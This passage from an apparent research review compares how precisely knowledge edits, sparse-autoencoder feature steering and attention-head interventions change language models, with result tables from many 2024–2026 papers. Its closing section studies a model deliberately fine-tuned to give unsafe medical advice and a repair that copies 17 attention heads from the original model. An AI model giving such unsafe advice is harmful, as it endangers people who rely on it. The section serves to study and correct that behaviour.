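AlphaEdit broke down between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, while NMKE still gave the new answer to 86 percent of questions after 5,000. But NMKE's edits steadily damaged the model. By 5,000 edits, its locality score had fallen by about two-fifths, and its accuracy on GSM8K maths problems had dropped from 0.64 at 3,000 edits to 0.40. On CounterFact, locality had fallen to 0.38 after 2,000 edits, although edit success was still 0.98.

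NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit depends on the model. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit didn't break down, and after 2,000 edits the two methods were almost level (0.89 and 0.90 on edit success, 0.62 and 0.65 on locality). On Qwen2.5 7B, NMKE scored 0.96 on edit success and AlphaEdit scored 0.92. The mask seems to help much more when there is a collapse to postpone.

Liu and colleagues also tested a soft mask, which scales each neuron's update by its importance score instead of cancelling some updates entirely. It uses the same information as NMKE about which neurons matter but changes nearly every neuron. After 1,000 edits, it did about as well as NMKE on edit success (0.96) but worse on locality (0.67 against 0.77). Later in the sequence, its edit success fell to 0.72 and its locality to 0.19, while NMKE's results barely changed. Good importance scores evidently weren't enough to keep the model stable,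 and NMKE did so by leaving many neurons unchanged.

Another experiment split the mask into neurons that were both general and specific, roughly a tenth of each layer, and neurons that were only one or the other. After 1,000 edits, changing only the overlapping neurons gave an edit success of 0.72 and a locality of 0.84. Changing only the others, a larger group, gave 0.82 for both measures, and changing the full mask gave an edit success of 0.95 and a locality of 0.77. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to what the neurons do. Group size would explain them equally well, since edit success rises and locality falls as the group gets larger. Testing random masks of the same three sizes would show whether the type of neuron matters.

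The labels may be wrong too. In Llama 2 7B, Liu and colleagues zeroed the ten highest-scoring neurons that were active across several biology and chemistry tests. Accuracy on college biology fell from 37.5 to 4.2 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and the model produced brackets and stray symbols. These neurons may have more to do with producing an answer at all than with general knowledge.

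A mask either lets a neuron change freely or prevents it from changing at all. *FisherEdit* (2026) instead penalises changes using Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a model's predictions respond to a change in its weights. Its overall score on CounterFact was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's on three models, mostly because of better results on paraphrases (portability) and neighbouring subjects (locality). These gains are small, but they cover both measures, whereas NMKE improved only locality on the same dataset. After 1,000 edits, NMKE scored higher than AlphaEdit on locality (0.50 against 0.32) but lower on paraphrases (0.65 against 0.76).

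## Are learned features cleaner targets than neurons?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping that each feature will represent one concept, so that editing it changes only one thing. So far, features have worked better for detecting concepts than for editing the model. They often respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do, but the effect of changing one varies with the text and is hard to predict from the feature's label. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, features offer less of an improvement over them.

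### Adding and clamping

To strengthen feature $j$, one can add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha f_j$$

Every token then gets the same push. The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by encoding $x$, setting $a_j$ to $c$, decoding the result and adding back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. Everything except feature $j$ cancels, which leaves

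$$x' = x + (c - a_j(x))\, f_j$$

Clamping a feature also adds its decoder direction, but by an amount that depends on the text. Suppose a feature for the Olympics has an activation of 8 on an article about the Games and 0 on a recipe. Clamping it to 5 would weaken the concept in the article and push the recipe towards it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a fixed amount instead, to avoid pushing different texts in opposite directions.

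Clamping a feature to zero, which ablates it, is the most local of these edits because it changes nothing where the feature is already inactive. An edit that strengthens a concept lacks this limit, since it usually has to work on text where the feature would otherwise be inactive.

### How a dictionary can mislead an editor

An editor must decide whether to keep the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Passing only the reconstruction to the next layer changes how the model processes every text, even with no features edited. Adding this error back avoids the problem, but the error may contain part of the concept being edited. For example, clamping a "Tokyo" feature to zero leaves any trace of Tokyo in the error untouched.

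A concept may also have more than one feature, since training tends to split broad features into narrower ones as a dictionary gets larger. A feature for the Olympics might become separate features for the Summer Games and the Winter Games, and ablating one would leave the other. *The Knowledge Microscope* compared dictionaries of 9,216 to 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and describes this kind of splitting, although its evidence is mainly that maps of the active features looked alike at every size.

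*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) proposes adding neighbouring features to the edit. In its experiments, the features whose activations correlated best with the target behaviour were not the best ones to steer with. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking that keeps only the top few probably omits useful ones. However, each added feature may have its own side effects.

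A narrow feature can also absorb some of the cases that a broader feature should cover. Let $c$ be the direction for capital cities and $t$ the direction for whatever is specific to Tokyo. Reconstructing a text about Tokyo as $c + t$ takes two active features. Training rewards using fewer, so the dictionary may learn a single Tokyo feature with the direction $c + t$. The capital-city feature then fires on Paris and Cairo but not on Tokyo. Ablating it would leave the information that Tokyo is a capital in place, and ablating the Tokyo feature would remove that information along with everything specific to Tokyo. A reader can't detect this problem from the broad feature's label, because the label fits the texts that activate the feature most strongly, which are all about capital cities.

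### Erasing private facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* compares neurons and features most directly as targets for a weight edit. The researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as a person's social security number, and wrote six phrasings of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on these facts, then tried to erase them by setting weights in the MLP layers to zero.

The neuron method zeroes the whole output vector of each neuron it selects. The feature method, FeatureEdit, uses the autoencoder's decoder to calculate how strongly each neuron in the layer takes part in the feature. It then zeroes weights in the layer's output matrix at the positions where that number exceeds a threshold. The table gives the approximate scores.

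| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Private fact no longer given | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Private fact no longer given when rephrased | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Features did better on every measure, with wide margins on paraphrases and unrelated questions. But the neuron method is a weak baseline. It damages the model so badly that it answers only a fifth of unrelated questions correctly, while methods that train new output vectors, such as Pan and colleagues', get far better locality by editing a few neurons. FeatureEdit also aims to zero single weights instead of whole vectors, so it may do less harm simply because it changes less. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would have tested this.

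It is also unclear which weights the method zeroes, because the formulas use the same index for features and matrix rows, but a dictionary has many more features than the matrix has rows. The paper calls this way of mapping features back to weights suboptimal.

The same researchers also tested how selective the components were. They took features and neurons associated with five relations and ran 2,591 facts through the model, varying the share of facts that involved those relations from 0 to 100 percent. The features were almost inactive at 0 percent and became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even at 0 percent, and their average activation hardly changed between 60 and 100 percent.

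This is good evidence that features distinguish relations better than neurons do, but editing a single fact also requires distinguishing facts within the same relation. A feature that fires on every question about official languages would do well on this test, yet changing it could alter the model's answer for every country.

In another experiment, ablating the single most active feature lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron. However, these features came from the residual stream, which contains the output of all earlier layers. Removing one feature may therefore undo the work of many neurons at once, so it is not necessarily a small intervention even though it changes only one component.

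### A circuit of features for each fact

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit facts through features without changing the model's weights. They use transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder's features therefore stand in for the neurons of that layer. For each fact, SCAN works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active in each layer.
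2. Estimate how much each feature influences each later one, as the earlier feature's activation times a gradient. Put these direct influences in a matrix $A$.
3. Add up the influence along paths of every length, $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$, and remove the weak connections. What remains is the circuit for the old answer.
4. From this circuit, keep the features that are active at the last token of the subject.
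5. Train new decoder directions $\hat f_j$ for these features so that the model gives the new answer. While the model runs, add the difference $\sum_j a_j(\hat f_j - f_j)$ to its activations.

SCAN traces the circuit of each new prompt and compares it with the stored one. It applies the edit only if the features they share make up at least about a quarter of all the distinct features in the two circuits.

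The table shows the percentage scores on CounterFact after 1,000 successive edits. GRACE and MELO also leave the original weights unchanged. They store each edit separately and apply it when an activation is close enough to a stored activation.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRACE | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
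| Llama 3.1 8B | MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SCAN | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | AlphaEdit | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | GRACE | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | MELO | 88.0 | 32.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | SCAN | 100.0 | 98.3 | 93.0 |

SCAN is the only one of these methods that does well on all three measures. On six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, it also kept the model's accuracy steady through 3,000 edits, while the accuracy of models edited with MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000. One would expect this, because SCAN leaves the weights unchanged and rarely activates on maths questions.

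SCAN and GRACE both install the new answer every time and rarely disturb other subjects, but GRACE's edits almost never apply to paraphrased prompts. The overlap between two sets of features therefore seems to be a much better way to detect a paraphrase than the distance between two activations. This comparison doesn't show whether features are also the best place to make the change. To test that, one could keep SCAN's detector but have it switch on a single learned vector, much as Cao and colleagues' method shifts activations only for prompts within the scope of an edit. If that worked as well, editing the features themselves would add little.

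The detector works only because Liu and colleagues discard most of the circuit. In one of their examples, a prompt asking for the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes activates two of the same features as a prompt about another Dutch speaker, Arend Lijphart. Both features promote the names of languages in general. With whole circuits from Qwen3 8B, the average overlap with the edited prompt was higher for locality prompts (0.30) than for paraphrases (0.26). When they kept only the features active at the end of the subject, the overlap was 0.59 for paraphrases and 0.16 for locality prompts.

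Those remaining features mostly identify the subject, which ROME's key also depends on. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects, so a detector like this should do well on them. A question about where Stieltjes was born is a harder test. If the prompt starts with his name, the same features are active at the end of the name whatever the question, so only the filter for influence on the answer could separate the two facts. The paper gives "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" as an example of a rephrased prompt, although that prompt is about a different fact.

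### Simple baselines against features

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered features related to social bias. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite that study as showing that changing a feature can affect behaviour in ways that can't be predicted from the texts that activate it.

In early 2025, a larger test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. It steered the models towards a concept, such as baseball, while they followed ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a method can't score well by producing nonsense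 that mentions the concept.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.615, and steering along SAE features scored 0.165. Even steering along the difference in means, the vector from the average activation on text without the concept to the average on text with it, scored higher than the features, at 0.239. With every method, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well.

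The features' labels may account for some of this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these automatically generated labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. They therefore also used 144 labelled examples per concept to pick the feature that detected it best. Detection improved greatly, with the chance that a text with the concept scored higher than one without it rising from 0.695 to 0.917. But steering with these features scored 0.157, slightly worse than before.

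AxBench shows that a feature is often a poor way to put a concept into a model's answers. It doesn't compare features with neurons, so it can't show which are cleaner targets. It also keeps the steering on for every instruction and doesn't check whether the model keeps unrelated facts. Low scores for fluency or for following instructions reveal general damage, but a model steered towards baseball could write a good poem about it and lose no points even if the steering also made it give wrong answers about Japan.

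### Features that detect and features that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) start from the gap between detecting and steering. They argue that people have been choosing features by the texts that activate them, and should instead choose them by their effect on the model's output.

They measure the two separately. For each feature, they multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They then take the token from the list that now ranks highest, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and calculate

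$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

This takes about one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering along it produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores.

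Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B without the features that had low output scores. The table shows their results next to those AxBench reported for the same two layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
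| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, filtered features scored close to LoRA but about half as high as prompting. Filtering explains only part of the improvement over the original result. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 in the original result to 0.387 without filtering, presumably because the two teams' steering methods differed in other ways. Filtering added another 0.083.

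Filtering also doesn't improve any single feature. Each concept in AxBench comes with its own feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts that are easier to steer, while the other methods were tested on all 500. A low output score is a useful warning for someone who wants to edit a particular concept, but the dictionary may not contain a better feature.

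Jørgensen and Hansen found that the output score matters less than this suggests. They labelled features by matching their activity to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA result for several forums, and removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. So features chosen only by what activates them can steer well if the labels are good. Prompting still beat feature steering, and it also did better with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for products.

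Combining features may work better than looking for a single good one, especially if training has split the concept across several features. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measures how often each feature fires on the kind of text the model should write, then combines many features into a vector meant to move the model's own firing rates towards those levels. The method limits how far the vector may push the firing rates from their levels on general text.

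Morise used this to make Llama 3.1 8B ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For four of the seven kinds, over 90 percent of the questions were of the intended kind at the best steering strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the method worked better than an instruction in the prompt for five of the seven kinds. As in AxBench, stronger steering eventually made the text less fluent. These results suggest that features can control a narrow choice well, but steering with a vector made of a hundred features is not an edit to one clean component.

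### Predicting side effects

An editor who could predict which features have few side effects could use only those. Duan tested whether this can be predicted, using 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan added its decoder direction at the last token of many short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some weakly or not at all, and others were chosen at random.

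Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the scores of all possible next tokens on passage $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average change. A feature is stable if its effects on different passages lie along the same line, even if some of them point in opposite directions:

$$\text{Stability} = \operatorname*{mean}_i \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

Collateral spread measures how many other features the edit disturbs. Duan ran a second autoencoder at a later layer, counted the features there whose activations moved by more than 0.05, and divided by the size of the effect on the output:

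$$\text{Collateral} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i\, \#\{\text{later features that moved by more than } 0.05\}}{\operatorname{mean}_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

Without the division, a feature could look clean just because steering it did very little.

The predictors use only information available before steering. They include how often and how strongly a feature fires, which other features fire with it, how much its decoder direction directly changes the token scores, and how crowded that direction is, measured by its average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowding probably matters because a small push of size $\alpha$ along the decoder direction $f_j$ changes a later feature by roughly $\alpha\, g \cdot f_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of that later feature's activation. If many other features lie close to $f_j$, the push is more likely to overlap with directions that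 later features respond to.

In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features moved. The rank correlation was 0.466, which accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in ranks. But no single predictor was best in all four models. The size of the direct effect on token scores best predicted how many later features moved in Llama (0.464) and Pythia (0.391). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between the length of the encoder direction and a signed version of stability, which counts opposite effects against a feature (0.350).

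These correlations use the raw count of disturbed features, so a direction might disturb more features only because it changes the token scores more. The next test is more useful because it divides the count by the size of the effect. Duan trained a model on some of the features, used it to rank features left out of its training, and steered the ones ranked cleanest and messiest on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features, chosen to have similar predicted effect sizes.

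| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had a collateral of 0.209 per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for those predicted to be messy, a reduction of about a quarter. The two groups had almost the same actual effect on the output (12.82 and 12.85), so a difference in strength doesn't explain the gap. Their stability was no better. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean did significantly better on both measures. In Pythia they did so only on stability, and in Gemma only on collateral, by about 4 percent.

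An editor would gain less than the table suggests, because the table compares the features with the best predictions to those with the worst. In GPT-2, the clean features were 0.071 more stable than the messy ones but only 0.032 more stable than randomly chosen features. The benefit can also depend on the dictionary. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary of 32,000 features with one of 128,000, side effects were still predictable, but using the predictions to select features helped less consistently.

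As a measure of off-target effects, collateral inherits the flaws of the second dictionary. If training has split one concept into five features, a single change to that concept may count five times. Collateral also counts changes to related and unrelated concepts equally, even though an edit to the host city of the Olympics should affect some related concepts.

The low stability scores in the two larger models may matter more than the differences between groups. A score of 1 would mean that a feature's effects on the output all pointed in the same or exactly opposite directions. Even the features predicted to be clean scored only 0.220 in Llama and 0.174 in Gemma, so the same push had quite different effects on different passages.

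### The same feature in different contexts

Hoang and colleagues studied this inconsistency in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time at a middle layer, in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded how every token's score changed. They compared each result with a run on the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction instead of the original activation, so that reconstruction error wouldn't count as an effect of the feature. They repeated this with three kinds of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features.

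Removing a feature associated with a city's country rarely changed the output in one consistent direction. Across the three autoencoders, 10,632 of these features had enough usable contexts to analyse, and only 25 had such a consistent effect. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14 and 36 percent had effects that varied along a small number of directions. Most of the rest had no clear pattern. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might make other countries more likely in one sentence and affect languages in another.

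Other features were active whenever the model carried out an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word that had followed the same phrase earlier. These were even less consistent, with only 3 of 239 having a single direction. This isn't necessarily an off-target effect, because a feature that always helps with copying should still promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

The model relied on its features for such operations. In one task, it had to give the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating nine other features with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6 percent on average. However, no fixed vector favours the right label in every prompt, so these results don't show that adding one could steer the task.

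The count of 25 depends on the cutoffs Hoang and colleagues chose for a consistent direction, and it comes from one layer of a fairly small model. It also doesn't show that neurons would do better. A feature's decoder direction is fixed, just like a neuron's output vector, and the variation arises when later layers process the change together with the rest of the text. Running the same analysis on neurons would show how much of the inconsistency is specific to features and how much occurs with any small change in the middle of a model.

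## How precise are edits to attention heads?

An attention head is a larger component than a neuron, and most heads seem to have more than one function. Editing a few heads can change a behaviour substantially, but researchers rarely check what else changes.

### What changes when a head changes

A neuron's output always lies along one fixed vector, but a head's output can change direction with the text. At position $i$, the head adds this to the residual stream:

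$$\text{head}_i(x) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much the head copies from position $j$ to position $i$, and the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, set what it copies.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each head can write to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and ablating the head removes its output in all 128 dimensions. A head's value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, together have about a million weights, compared with 4,096 in a neuron's output vector. Each group of four heads shares its key and value matrices, so changing either matrix affects all four heads.

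An edit that lowers a head's attention weight on "Tokyo" also raises its weight on other tokens, because the attention weights at each position sum to 1.

### Heads with several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the jobs of every head in GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector, before the output matrix, and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature direction $d_i$ then consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes:

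$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers read the ten features with the highest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different tasks. Like counts of a neuron's concepts, this estimate depends on a judgement of what counts as related, and it doesn't measure how often a head does each task.

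They checked one head without using the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and also to complete web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". When they ablated each head in that layer separately, head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks. Ablating this head to stop the model from writing links would also make the model worse at copying digits.

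Heads that seem to be duplicates can do different things. For example, two heads in layer 5 both help continue repeated text. Kissane and colleagues changed the text so that only one token before the prediction matched the earlier passage, instead of several. The first head's average attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, suggests that each head in a larger model has even more functions, which would make ablating it less precise.

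A single job can also involve several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for attention layers, using thousands of small units that each write along one direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, and the replacement for a layer has about 32,000 units. About a quarter of the learned units did work that the original model split among several heads. For example, one unit for Pythia-160M predicts "you" from an earlier occurrence of the same phrase, and two of the original heads contribute almost equally to it. Ablating either head would remove only part of this job and would also disrupt that head's other jobs.

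Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, came to a similar conclusion by splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into parts. The parts in its attention layers typically span multiple heads. Editing a single head can therefore change more than intended, or only some of what was intended.

### Too much attention to the edited subject

Heads can also spread the damage from edits made elsewhere. ROME changes only MLP weights, but this changes the input to later heads. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* that some heads then attend too strongly to the edited subject, and that this explains much of the damage to other answers.

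One way to test an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York is to ask the model for another attribute of the tower, such as its colour. Another is to state the new fact and then ask where the Louvre is. An answer passes if the original object is still more probable than the new one. Across 1,683 facts, ROME lowered GPT-J's score from 79.7 to 11.9 percent on the first test and from 62.0 to 30.4 percent on the second. On questions about other subjects that don't mention the edited one, the score fell only from 82.4 to 80.3 percent.

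The more an edit changed the attention weights, the more probable the wrong answer was (correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on the two tests). Wang and colleagues got better evidence of the cause by restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model, which reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54 percent on one test and 90 percent on the other.

Their remedy, selective attention drift restriction (SADR), adds a penalty while ROME trains the output vector for the edited subject:

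1. In each layer of the unedited model, find the highest attention weight that any head gives to the subject's last token from the end of the prompt.
2. During training, select the heads that now exceed this maximum. Call this set $H_l$ for layer $l$.
3. Penalise the distance between the old attention weights $A$ and the new ones $A'$ in those heads:

$$\sum_l \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{l,h} \,\|\, A'_{l,h}\big)$$

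The heads' own weights stay the same, and the selection can differ for every fact. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Same subject, other relations | Other subjects, after stating the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
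| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Unedited | 17.0 | 17.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME | 99.9 | 98.8 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME with SADR | 99.8 | 96.1 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

SADR recovered more than half of what ROME lost on other subjects, but only 23 to 29 percent of what ROME lost on other relations. Edit success hardly changed, and the score on paraphrases fell by about three points. But GPT-J's average probability for the new answer on paraphrases fell much further, from 76.9 to 53.7 percent.

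Restraining only the selected heads gave better edit success and better locality than restraining all of them. But the extra attention is probably necessary for some edits. In 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues blocked the training signal that passes through the attention weights, so that training could not make the edit attract attention. For about half the facts, the edit still worked, and the score on other subjects rose from 16.0 to 40.3 percent. For the rest, that score rose from 9.0 to 37.7 percent, but edit success fell from 98.4 to 71.4 percent.

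### Prompts that bring back the old fact

Late attention heads can also counteract an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but goes back to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. They tried a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, and a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

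After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B went back to the old answer in 55, 62 and 38 percent of these tests. AlphaEdit did worse on the first two (73 and 68 percent) and slightly better on the third (35 percent). Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the extra text had already made an edited model revert, so these figures don't measure how often edits fail in general.

To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the extra text and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The old answer overtook the new one only when they copied from late layers. Some late attention layers seemed to add the old answer, while the MLP layers did not.

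They then multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and selected the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10 percent. In Llama edited with ROME, zeroing these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 percent, so the old answer was still more likely. Raising the threshold to 30 percent, which selected fewer heads, worked almost as well in Llama (the old answer's probability fell to 37.6 percent) but much less well in Qwen2.5 7B.

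Xie and colleagues did not compare these heads with random ones or test what else the ablation changed. The heads may also be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of text mention it. A model that had lost the fact might still complete "Apple Apple Apple Tim Cook is employed by" with "Apple". Repeating the name of a company that never employed Cook would show how much of the effect is copying. Copying may not explain the whole effect, because Xie and colleagues found similar heads in models trained to forget facts, where the extra text was an optimised string that need not contain the answer.

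### One direction inside a head

Ablating a whole head to suppress "Apple" also removes everything else it writes. To find a narrower target, Xie and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's output matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_O = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_O z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the head's output before it reaches this matrix. Each part works somewhat like a neuron, because $v_i$ determines how much the head writes and the singular vector $u_i$ is the direction it writes in. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another.

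Setting one $\lambda_i$ to zero removes one of the 128 directions in a Llama 3.1 8B head and leaves the other 127 parts of the output unchanged. It has no effect on text where $v_i \cdot z$ is zero. Subtracting $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ from $W_O$ makes the change permanent.

Editing a head's singular vectors separately is useful only if the head's functions line up with those vectors. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that directions within a single head have distinct functions, such as marking which entity is important and starting a sequence. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, also found different interpretations for different singular vectors of the same head in Llama 3.2 1B. But the decomposition depends only on the weights and gives each head a limited number of directions, so if a head handles more concepts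 than it has directions, some concepts must share a direction.

Xie and colleagues ranked the directions in their selected heads by how much each contributed to the old answer, then ablated the top ones. The table shows average probabilities for Llama 3 8B edited with ROME.

| Directions ablated in each head | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 16.1 |
| Top 5 percent (about 6) | 52.8 | 20.5 |
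| Top 10 percent (about 13) | 48.6 | 22.7 |
| Top 20 percent (about 26) | 43.4 | 25.1 |

Ablating the top fifth of directions lowered the probability of the old answer by 18 points and raised that of the new answer by 9. Ablating whole heads lowered the old answer's probability by 21.6 points and raised the new answer's by 4.2. Ablating the top fifth of directions raised the new answer's probability more than ablating whole heads did in five of six combinations of model and editor. Perhaps the remaining directions support the new answer, and ablating the whole head removes that support. The comparison is rough because the starting probabilities in the two experiments differ by up to nine points.

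A narrow change to a head can still affect many facts. If a direction promotes "Toronto", removing it to stop the model from naming Toronto as a television network's headquarters could also weaken its answer about where the CN Tower is. Nobody has tested these ablations on questions like that. The ranking of directions also depends on the prompt and the answer being suppressed, so a permanent edit would first need a set of directions that works across prompts.

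### Repairing a model with 17 heads

A small experiment in 2026 used attention heads to correct a model's behaviour rather than a fact. The researcher took a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, ran it alongside the original model, and copied some of the original's activations into it. This is steering, and it requires keeping both models in memory.

The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of 2,368 neurons each. The researcher ranked these 1,008 units by how much the fine-tuning had changed their weights and tested the top 200 separately on multiple-choice medical questions. The researcher then added the most effective units to the set one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the medical score without lowering a score on school science questions too much.

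The final set contained 17 heads and no blocks of neurons, even though the fine-tuning had changed MLP weights. The units that fine-tuning changed most did not have the largest effects on behaviour (rank correlation −0.167). A language model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
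| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Copy 17 heads from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Put three safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Remove one direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Add an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Change one learned feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

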